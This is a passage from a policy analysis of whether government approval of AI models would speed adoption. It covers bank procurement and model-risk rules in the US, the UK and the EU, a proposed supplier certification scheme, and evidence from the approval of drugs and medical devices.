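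The AI Act is stricter about high-risk uses, such as assessing whether a person should get credit. Systems for these uses must go through a conformity assessment, which the provider usually carries out itself. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of products such as medical devices and machinery. They can't have delayed a product's release in Europe before then, unless the company held it back in anticipation.

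American AI products have often reached Europe late, but the best-known delays were over privacy, not the AI safety rules that people sometimes blame for slowing adoption. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world on 10 May 2023 but to the EU only on 13 July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Meta postponed its assistant's European launch in June 2024 when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. The assistant arrived about nine months later, in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States.

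Apple blamed competition law when it kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU. In June 2024 it said that the Digital Markets Act, which forces large platforms to work with rivals' products, could oblige it to weaken security. The features came to iPhones in the United States on 28 October 2024 and in the EU 154 days later, on 31 March 2025. From October, Europeans could use the same features on Macs set to American English. The Digital Markets Act rules in question covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, whereas privacy and AI safety law applied to both. Competition law, or Apple's reaction to it, is therefore by far the most likely cause of the delay.

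The clearest case of Europeans losing access to a frontier model over a safety concern occurred when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The restriction cut off customers everywhere, although no European authority had objected to the model.

### The delays compared

| Case | Period | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12–30 June 2026 | 18 | American export control, after release |
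| Mythos 5, for selected American organisations | 12–26 June 2026 | 14 | American export control, after release |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June – 9 July 2026 | 13 | Restriction at the American government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Summer 2026 | "Several weeks" | OpenAI's own safety work |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | From the end of June 2026 | At least 26 | Not public |
| Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra | September–November 2026 | No delay reported | – |
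| Ernie Bot, China | 16 March – 31 August 2023 | 168 | Mostly waiting for rules, then approval |
| Bard, EU | 10 May – 13 July 2023 | 64 | Privacy law |
| Meta's assistant, EU | 14 June 2024 – 20 March 2025 | 279 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | 28 October 2024 – 31 March 2025 | 154 | Competition law |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because they are measured from different events, such as a withdrawal, a preview or a launch in another country, and the delays affected people differently. Fable 5's customers lost a product they were already using, while Europeans waiting for Bard could use ChatGPT.

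The table also has no comparison group. Measuring how long the government's request delayed GPT-5.6 would require knowing when OpenAI would have launched it otherwise, and no similar model went through the same weeks without such a request. Apple Intelligence comes closest to a fair comparison because the Macs can serve as a comparison group, but that case concerns competition law.

The selection of cases is biased too. Government-tested models that launch on time don't make the news, so a list of known delays exaggerates how long review usually takes. On the other hand, the list leaves out launches that companies scheduled later to allow time for testing, and models they decided not to build.

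Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. For each model, CAISI and the developer could publish the planned launch date, the day the government got access, the day testing ended and the actual launch date. Researchers could also compare models just above the NSA's threshold for "covered frontier models" with models just below it, since the two groups should differ mainly in how the government treats them. But nobody outside the government can make that comparison while the threshold is classified.

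## How a bank buys an AI model, and what an approval could replace

A new model may not reach a bank's customers until long after its release, because the bank's staff first examine the supplier, the model and the contract. Staff at every other bank that wants the same model do much the same work. Government approval can speed adoption in banking only if it saves some of this work.

Suppose a bank wants a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about cards, payments and accounts. It would rent an existing model, probably through a cloud provider, connect it to its help pages and customer records, and pass difficult cases to staff. The bank didn't build the model and can't see how it works inside, so it has to rely on what the supplier discloses and on its own tests.

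### What supervisors expect

Three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a faulty model or misused a sound one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which does not fit a chatbot well. A footnote explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

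Despite the omission, generative tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted. But an American bank that buys a chatbot has no official list of model checks, and American Banker concluded that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many of the questions themselves. More guidance may follow. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and the other two agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Separate American guidance from 2023 covers banks' dealings with suppliers of every kind, from planning to the end of the contract.

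Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, uses a broader definition. Its Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024, treats a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a chatbot can count as one. The statement formally applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA expects them to hold a supplier's model to the same standards as one they built. According to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), the Bank and the PRA told ministers in April 2026 that they would build on these principles, which apply to any technology.

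The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs the computer services that financial firms buy, including a model that a bank reaches over the internet. It covers security, continuity of service and contracts, but does not require a chatbot's answers to customers to be correct.

### From choosing a use to monitoring the results

The bank starts by deciding what the model may do. Explaining how to replace a lost card carries little risk, but poor advice to someone who has missed three mortgage payments could do serious harm. Under SS1/23, the bank records each model in an inventory and gives it a risk tier, which determines how thorough the later checks should be. The American guidance similarly ranks the models it covers by purpose and by how much business depends on them. Under DORA, the bank must decide whether the service supports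 a "critical or important function", because stricter rules apply if it does.

Next, the bank looks into the supplier's finances, owners, subcontractors and history of security breaches. The 2023 American guidance lets banks match the depth of this work to the risk. DORA adds a check on whether the bank would depend too heavily on one supplier. The result of that check differs between banks, but the other findings are nearly the same for every bank.

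The security team asks how the supplier encrypts data, how it separates each client's data, and whether it trains its models on what customers type. The team may also test whether hidden instructions in a message can make the model reveal someone else's details. One good test could answer most of these questions for every bank, but it could not cover the bank's own connections, such as which customer records the chatbot can open. British and EU law also requires a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. At roundtables in late 2025, firms told the Bank of England (2026) that these assessments slowed their AI projects.

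Validation is the bank's test of whether the model works well enough for its purpose. For the models it covers, the American guidance divides validation into examining the design, comparing outputs with actual results, and monitoring the model over time. Examining the design of a rented frontier model is difficult because the supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought banks could no longer rely on tracing how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. At an April meeting summarized in the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), American firms also reported trouble validating generative AI by traditional methods.

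For the customer-service model, the bank might write realistic questions about its own products, agree on the right answers and ask staff to grade the replies. To be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, it would need about 3,000 graded answers with no serious errors. At three minutes each, the grading alone would take 150 hours. Another bank's results would help little, because the right answers depend on each bank's fees and policies.

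Lawyers negotiate the contract, often while the tests are still running. DORA requires terms on where the supplier keeps data, how it will help after an incident and when the bank can end the contract. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and an exit plan. The bank will probably want notice before the supplier changes or retires the model. Participants in the roundtables said negotiations were slow because AI suppliers differed in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. Approving the model would not solve this, though a scheme that certified suppliers could include standard terms.

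Someone at the bank must then accept the remaining risk. SS1/23 makes a named senior manager responsible for the bank's management of model risk, and British regulators can hold senior managers personally accountable if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. DORA gives final responsibility for technology risk to the bank's management body. A certificate could form part of the evidence, but the manager would still have to decide whether it was enough for this use.

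After launch, the bank samples conversations, tracks complaints and repeats its tests when something changes. But in October 2025 the PRA told lenders that their monitoring of AI models was "not frequent enough", according to FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models*. Suppliers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after 84 days, so a slow bank could finish checking one model just as the next arrived.

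### Which checks an approval could replace

The table separates the checks that give the same answer for every bank from those that depend on how a bank uses the model.

| Step | Same for every bank | Depends on the bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | – | What the model may do, and how much harm a mistake could cause |
| Supplier due diligence | Finances, ownership, subcontractors, past breaches | How much the bank already depends on the supplier |
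| Security and data | The supplier's defences, its storage and use of data, resistance to known attacks | The bank's own connections and access rights, data protection assessment |
| Validation | General reliability, known weaknesses | Accuracy on the bank's own products and data, fair treatment, explanations |
| Legal terms | Standard clauses on audits, incidents and exit | Price, service levels, liability |
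| Sign-off | – | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | New versions, newly discovered flaws | Complaints and errors in the bank's own service |

An approval can replace only checks in the middle column, and probably not all of them. The bank would still have to confirm that the approval covers the version it is buying, including the safeguards and the cloud provider it will use.

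If the bank later used the same model to help assess loan applications, the right-hand column would get longer. American law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Whether a lender complies depends on its applicants, data and lending policy, so a test before the model's release can't determine it. More generally, according to the American guidance, similar models can present different risks at two banks, and even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it.

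### Rees's proposal and the British adoption plan

Harriet Rees of Starling Bank has proposed a central test of AI models to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so that banks don't each have to repeat the same checks. According to FStech, she said that banks now rely on internal checks without a shared benchmark, and that everyone assumes the other firms have done their due diligence, but "we've not done that independent assessment". She argued that a central test would reduce duplication and reassure the government about the American models on which British banks depend. Rees described it as a "fail-safe" that would leave banks' own controls in place.

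She thought AISI was the most obvious body to run the tests. She advised against giving the job to a single-sector regulator because many industries use the same general-purpose models. AISI already tests frontier models, but only for severe dangers, so it would have to develop new tests for the everyday reliability and data handling that matter to a bank.

The government turned the idea down. A spokesperson said that AISI focused on security research and that ministers were "not exploring expanding its remit" to cover assurance or tests of suppliers' models. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, gave Parliament a milder answer on 1 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that existing rules already require financial firms to manage the risks of the AI models they use, and that AISI is focused on understanding the most serious risks.

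The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which the Treasury published on 14 July, gives the work to industry instead. Rees prepared it with Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, the Treasury's other AI champion. Its sixth recommendation is a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would certify AI suppliers against agreed standards in areas such as transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection. Regulators might then accept the certificate as evidence of "baseline due diligence" by any firm using the model. Each firm would still be responsible for managing the risks of its own use.

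Under the plan, a private assessor would certify the model, at least at first. A central body could adopt the scheme later, and regulators could count certification towards some of their model risk requirements. The plan compares the scheme to SOC 2, a standard type of audit report on a supplier's controls that many software buyers already request. FedRAMP, the American government's shared security approval for cloud services, is based on a similar idea. The plan sets no date for the scheme and rates it a medium priority, below clearer guidance from regulators.

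Freshfields' *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the Treasury accepted the recommendations. The government changed almost immediately afterwards, but techUK, which represents technology companies, expected the work to continue under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 2026). techUK welcomed the certificate as a clear way for suppliers to earn credibility with banks.

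Some other parts of the plan have advanced. In October the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). But the certification scheme does not appear to have started by early December, and no standard or assessor is public.

### Federal tests as a signal to American banks

American banks might instead use the tests their government already runs. The day after the White House confirmed its testing framework in August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks could soon treat a federal test almost as a seal of inspection. Banks already ask technology suppliers for security reviews and compliance certificates, so they could easily ask about the federal test too. If enough banks did, developers might find it hard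 to refuse a voluntary test.

The article, in a payments trade publication, adds that a bank should find out which capabilities the government examined, which weaknesses it found and what safeguards followed. The bank should also ask whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether a major upgrade would lead to a new test. For now, it would have to ask the developer. Without the answers, the bank would learn little from the words "federally tested", since the government also tests models with serious weaknesses.

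Even full disclosure would cover only a small part of the bank's list, because the benchmark in the executive order measures advanced cyber capabilities. Evidence that a model's safeguards resist attack would help the bank's security team, but PYMNTS points out that a federal test can't show what happens once a bank connects the model to its own payment systems, customer data and approval rules. For now, the tests are more likely to add an item to banks' checklists than to save them much work.

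### How much work a shared test could save

Some invented figures illustrate how much time a broader test might save. Suppose that 50 banks each assess 10 models, spending 200 hours per model on common checks and 300 on checks specific to the bank's use. Together the banks spend 50 × 10 × 500 = 250,000 hours, including 100,000 on common checks.

If a shared test takes 1,000 hours per model and removes 80% of each bank's common checks, the banks still spend 20,000 hours on common checks and 150,000 on use-specific ones. With 10,000 hours for the shared tests, the total falls to 180,000 hours, a saving of 28%.

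The general formula is

*saving = share of work that is common × share of common work removed − cost of the shared test*

where the cost of the shared test is a proportion of the banks' original work. Here it is 10,000 out of 250,000 hours, or 4%, so the saving is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.28. The next table changes the common share and leaves everything else the same.

| Common share of a bank's checks | Total hours with a shared test | Saving |
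|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,000 | 0% |
| 20% | 220,000 | 12% |
| 40% | 180,000 | 28% |
| 60% | 140,000 | 44% |
| 80% | 100,000 | 60% |

Common checks probably make up the largest share of the work for simple uses, such as helping staff draft emails, and the smallest share for lending. Suppose a lending model needs the same 200 hours of common checks but 1,800 hours of use-specific ones. The shared test still saves 140 hours per assessment, after subtracting the time spent on the test itself, but that is only 7% of the total. Certificates would therefore save the smallest proportion of work on the uses that need the most checking.

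With the original figures, the shared test saves work only if at least seven banks use it. The saving is 12% with 10 banks and can't exceed 32%, however many join. Model updates could also reduce the saving. It would fall from the original 28% to 16% if each model had three major updates and the assessor repeated the whole test for each one, while the banks would have checked only the first version. A narrower test, such as a federal cyber test that replaced 20 of the 200 common hours, would save each bank only 4% of its work.

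Saving hours of work does not necessarily bring the launch forward. Suppose that security checks take 6 weeks, the contract takes 10 and validation takes 12. If the three teams work at the same time, the bank is ready after 12 weeks, even if a certificate cuts the security checks to one week. If they work one after another, the certificate cuts the wait from 28 weeks to 23. Approval would speed adoption most at banks where the common checks delay everything else, or where the full set of checks is more work than the bank can take on. A small bank that couldn't spare 500 hours might manage 340.

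### What banks say holds them back

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the two surveys had different respondents and scope.

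Most firms are careful about what they let AI do. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. 16% used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. An approval could therefore increase adoption more in these sensitive uses than in office work, but these uses also need the most checks by the bank itself.

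*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the most common major constraint on using third-party AI was information security and operational resilience, which 40% of respondents cited. Limited transparency came second, at 34%. In a separate question about governance, 54% had difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models and 49% had difficulty overseeing third-party systems.

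None of these figures directly measures demand for an official approval. A good certificate could help with transparency and part of the security concern, so assurance, broadly defined, ranks fairly high. But a certificate for a model can't stop the supplier's data centre from failing, and it only partly solves the problem of applying model risk principles, because the bank must still validate its own use of the model.

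Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. This complicates the duplication example, which assumes that every bank carries out the common checks itself. Where banks mostly take the supplier's word, a shared test would save fewer hours but do more to improve their decisions, because it would replace the supplier's assurances with an independent assessment.

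The Bank of England's roundtables help explain the figures. Participants said that cautious risk departments might delay AI projects, partly because of a shortage of expertise and partly because the departments wanted to be able to prove they had met supervisors' expectations. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers, an idea similar to the adoption plan's scheme. But most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA also discussed its model risk principles with chief risk officers and will do so again in 2026.

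Other obstacles have little to do with approval. In the 2024 version of the British survey, data protection ranked first among regulatory constraints, and the safety, security and robustness of models ranked first among non-regulatory ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). A newer global survey, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, found persistent problems with poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff. A bank whose customer records are spread across incompatible databases will struggle to launch a chatbot even if the model is approved.

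American evidence is less precise, since it comes from the Treasury's April meeting rather than a count of firms. Participants wanted clear and consistent federal rules, and they saw room for standards governing dealings between financial firms and their suppliers. They also mentioned the cost of data, especially for smaller firms. Some suggested a shared test environment where firms could pool data and try AI tools under simulated market conditions. Firms could test a model there on realistic financial tasks, which could cover some of the use-specific checks that a general certificate can't.

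### Whether supervisors would accept a certificate

A certificate saves little work if a bank expects its supervisor to ask for the same checks again. Under the British plan, regulators may accept certificates, but neither the PRA nor the FCA appears to have promised to. Risk departments that already do extra work to prove their compliance would probably keep doing it. If banks repeated half the checks that the shared test was supposed to remove, the saving in the example would fall from 28% to 12%. If they repeated all of them, the total would rise to 260,000 hours, 4% more than without the test.

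Existing rules suggest that a bank could rely partly on an approval. The American guidance of 2023 lets banks use independent certificates and share due diligence with other banks, although each remains responsible for its own decisions. The new model risk guidance lets outside parties validate a supplier's product if the bank oversees their work, but it doesn't apply to generative AI. The PRA expects banks to judge whether a certificate for an important outsourced service covers enough, and not to treat its existence as proof. Under DORA's detailed rules, a bank can use certificates for critical or important functions but can't rely on them alone over time. American, British and EU supervisors therefore already accept certificates as evidence, and the British plan would require no more than that.

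Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker, that the gap in the American guidance does not remove a bank's obligation to deal with the risks. Harker (2026) adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Examiners may therefore ask about a bank's chatbot, but without guidance the bank can't know which of their questions a certificate would answer.

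Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that differences between British, American and EU rules raised their costs and slowed adoption. If only British supervisors accepted a certificate, an international bank would still have to repeat the common checks for its other markets. Supervisors could reduce the uncertainty by stating which checks a certificate covers and when it expires, but they would then share the embarrassment if a certified model failed.

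### Dependence on the same few models

If certificates make some models much easier to buy, banks may all choose those models. An error that one bank could contain might then appear at dozens of banks on the same day. Under the American guidance, banks should consider how several of their own models might fail together, but a bank can't see how many of its competitors use the same supplier.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each model has a 2% chance per year of a failure serious enough to shut down customer service. If 50 banks spread themselves evenly over 10 models that fail independently, the chance that at least one model fails in a given year is about 18%, and a failure usually affects five banks. If all 50 use one model, the chance of a failure is 2%, but a failure affects every bank. On average, one bank a year loses service in both cases. If certification halves the single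 model's failure rate, the average falls to half a bank a year, but the chance that all 50 lose service together is still 1% a year, compared with practically zero for 10 independent models.

Banks already rely on a few AI suppliers, even without a government approval scheme. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many firms use several developers, but a firm that uses two models for different jobs cannot necessarily replace one with the other. In the British survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and for 63% when they looked one to three years ahead.

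Certification could increase or reduce concentration. If only a few models pass, or if bank staff rely on a certificate instead of their own judgment, as some investors once did with credit ratings, more banks will depend on the same models. But certificates also reduce the work of checking a backup model. In the duplication example, a bank spends 1,000 hours fully checking two models, and certificates for both would cut the bank's own work to 680 hours. A scheme that certified many suppliers and encouraged banks to keep a tested alternative might make the industry less dependent on any one supplier.

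A certificate offers no protection if a model becomes unavailable. When the American government restricted Fable 5 in June, customers everywhere lost access at once, however carefully they had checked the model. Britain partly addresses this risk by supervising critical suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Wraight notes that this oversight covers only resilience and that designation is not an authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but the adoption plan asks the Treasury and regulators to assess critical AI providers and designate them where appropriate.

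## What approval did in drugs, medical devices and cloud software

Makers of new drugs and high-risk medical devices need approval before they can sell in the United States, and companies that sell cloud software to the federal government generally need it too. Economists and auditors have studied these systems for decades, so their record is the best available guide to how approval might affect AI models. Most of the studies compare stricter with milder approval, and hardly any compare approval with none.

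### New drugs after the 1962 law

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA decided within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed the deadline, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested it. A slow regulator could then keep a drug off the market indefinitely, and the MONITOR Act would put AI developers in much the same position as drug companies.

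Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market. An average of 41.5 a year appeared in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 law, he fitted a model to the years up to 1962 that predicted new drugs from earlier growth in prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he blamed the law for the whole shortfall of about 25 a year. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated that the law cost them the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

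The size of the effect is uncertain. The model uses only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that earlier drop to market conditions and expected a recovery, but it might not have come even without the law. A comparison with Britain gave him some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Later work that accounted for research spending supported his conclusion less. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove that a drug worked. Discoveries may have been getting harder everywhere, and the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide had made companies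 and doctors more cautious.

The value of the missing drugs is also in dispute. Peltzman judged whether drugs worked mainly by whether doctors kept prescribing them. But the FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades. His article also leaves out any injuries the law prevented.

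The same data allow a rough test of whether approval speeds adoption. If stricter approval made doctors more confident, each new drug should have sold better than before. Peltzman noted that this could have led companies to develop more drugs. An important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of all prescriptions a year after launch, both before and after the law, even though companies had moved towards larger markets. This is evidence against a large confidence effect, but it is not strong, because the figure excludes oral contraceptives and diuretics, two of the most successful new categories, and because doctors before 1962 already knew that the FDA had checked each drug's safety.

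### Faster review in exchange for fees

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. A 1997 revision set the deadlines at 10 months for standard applications and 6 months for priority ones.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life at most. On these figures, the benefit was at least three times the harm. A later version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), points out that there was no agreed method for judging the agency's own record. Philipson and Sun, however, put the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety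 cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so the lowest gain only just exceeds the highest cost.

The years of life gained were converted from economic value rather than observed in patients. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that companies withdrew, so it misses injuries from drugs that stayed on sale.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker studied approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes their findings: approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and drugs approved in those last weeks were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of their data, and the most troublesome drugs may simply have taken the longest to review. Still, the finding is a warning for AI, where the American framework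 allows officials 30 days. If the government sets a short deadline without hiring enough testers, it risks rushed decisions without the extra capacity that the drug fees paid for.

### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

Approval may be slow because a product is new, or because nobody has decided what evidence the maker should provide. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, separated these explanations using 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next device submitted after its approval. Among drugs, the earliest entrants got slightly faster decisions. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk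 device to market.

The FDA sometimes opens a new category for a device whose technology it already understands, as it did for implanted defibrillators with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Stern found that the first heart device in an official category took five to seven months longer to get approved, even if the FDA had already approved something very similar, while being first with the technology itself added no measurable delay.

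Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA published guidance on what applications for several kinds of heart device should contain. Reviews then became much shorter.

| Device | Average review before guidance (months) | Average review after guidance (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Intravascular stents | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 |

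Overall, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. This evidence is promising but thin, since the table covers only 15 devices submitted after the guidance and 49 submitted before it. The FDA might have become faster with practice anyway. Some slow applications may still have been under review when Stern collected the data, which would make the later averages too short. The data also include only devices that the FDA eventually approved.

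The finding points to a problem with the American AI framework. A developer whose model is the first to show a new ability is in the same position as the first maker of a new device. The rules normally become clearer for later entrants, but AI developers can't study a classified benchmark the way stent makers could study the FDA's guidance.

### Lighter review for older devices

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence, and getting one through the FDA cost an average of $75 million in a survey of 204 mostly young firms. Most Class II devices need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost an average of $24 million. For Class I, registering the factory is usually enough. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar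 types that it did not move.

When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, patents rose by at least 140%, from about eight a year for each type of device. Entry by new firms rose by 600%, from about one new firm per decade to about seven. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications most. This pattern supports the argument that expensive review keeps companies out, but it is based on only 12 FDA decisions.

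Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after these moves, but the preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the safety results in an earlier version as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". With so few cases, a real increase in harm could easily have gone undetected.

More surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61–71% compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change. Prices of procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, but by only about 13% when professional medical coders rather than a language model matched devices to procedures. Patents increased less than in the first group, with no clear increase in the preferred comparison.

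The most likely reason for the safety gain is the threat of lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence, which they lost when their devices no longer needed clearance. Large companies, which had the most money to lose in court, improved safety the most. When the FDA stopped requiring clearance for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost this defence, and safety did not change. The legal effect of approving an AI model therefore deserves as much attention as the tests. If developers could use approval as a defence in court, they would have less reason to look for faults that the government had missed. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

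None of this supports skipping review for new technology such as ChatGPT, which is four years old. The FDA chose devices that it already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that the first kind of move makes safety worse unless the type of device has been around for about 30 years, and that the second kind does so unless it has been around for 63 years.

### Heart stents in the United States and Europe

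Opponents of approval object that it delays some products and keeps others off the market, while supporters value what buyers learn from the tests. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) accounts for both effects, using monthly prices and sales of coronary stents, small tubes that hold open an artery of the heart, at many hospitals from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private organisations certified that a stent was safe. In the United States, the FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant running a large trial.

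European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both places reached Europe 10 months earlier. The smaller American selection mattered less than it might seem, because the stents that never reached the US made up 81% of the products in Europe but only 23% of the stents used there. American doctors also had more evidence about the stents they used. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients, compared with 20% of the Europe-only stents, with an average of 280.

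Grennan and Town studied stents that were already on sale in Europe while American trials of them were still running. As the evidence came in, European doctors used these stents more, and their use became steadier. Use of stents that were not in American trials didn't change in either way, although doctors had been about equally unsure of both groups at the start. This is some of the best evidence that testing can increase adoption. However, information from the trials persuaded the European doctors, who didn't need to wait for the FDA's verdict. A confidential trial with the same verdict might have helped them much less.

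Grennan and Town then used a model of supply and demand to estimate the trial length that would benefit buyers most. They found that Europe would have gained from requiring about 16 or 17 more months of testing, and that American policy was close to the best available. The best length varies greatly by product, as the next table shows. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about how many companies would still enter the market.

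| Assumption | Best length of extra trials (months) | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Stents as they were | 16–17 | 5–7% |
| Quality varies half as much | 1–5 | Almost none |
| Quality varies twice as much | 19 | 12–14% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 9–17 | 4–7% |
| Trials are five times as precise | 10–12 | 14–15% |
| Trials are a fifth as precise | 0–1 | Almost none |

Precise tests are shorter and more valuable, because buyers soon learn nearly everything they could learn from a longer one. Poor tests aren't worth the wait, so a government that wants to review AI models should invest in better tests before it asks for more time.

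Learning after release could replace much of the waiting. If hospitals had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would have required no additional trials, and the total benefit would have been up to 18% higher. But they learned almost nothing from use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened next. Banks could do better with AI if they pooled their records of errors, though a rare failure might still take years to appear.

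Grennan and Town warn against applying their numbers to other products without care. Their buyers were specialists who followed the research closely. Their calculation also treats the stents as already invented, so it leaves out any research that the cost of American trials discouraged. Evidence on this effect is also limited in Europe, which has since tightened its device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, evidence that the resulting delays reduce innovation came mostly from companies' own accounts until recently. In a 2026 model, three extra years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices would raise development for the European market by about 13%, but that figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

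### AI devices that hospitals don't buy

The FDA has also approved many AI-enabled devices. Its public list contained about 1,250 by July 2025, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, such as software that checks scans for signs of a stroke. Nearly all came through the Class II route. The FDA and the industry have agreed on a target average of 112 days for decisions on that route, including the time companies take to answer questions. AI devices have typically taken somewhat longer, around four to five months.

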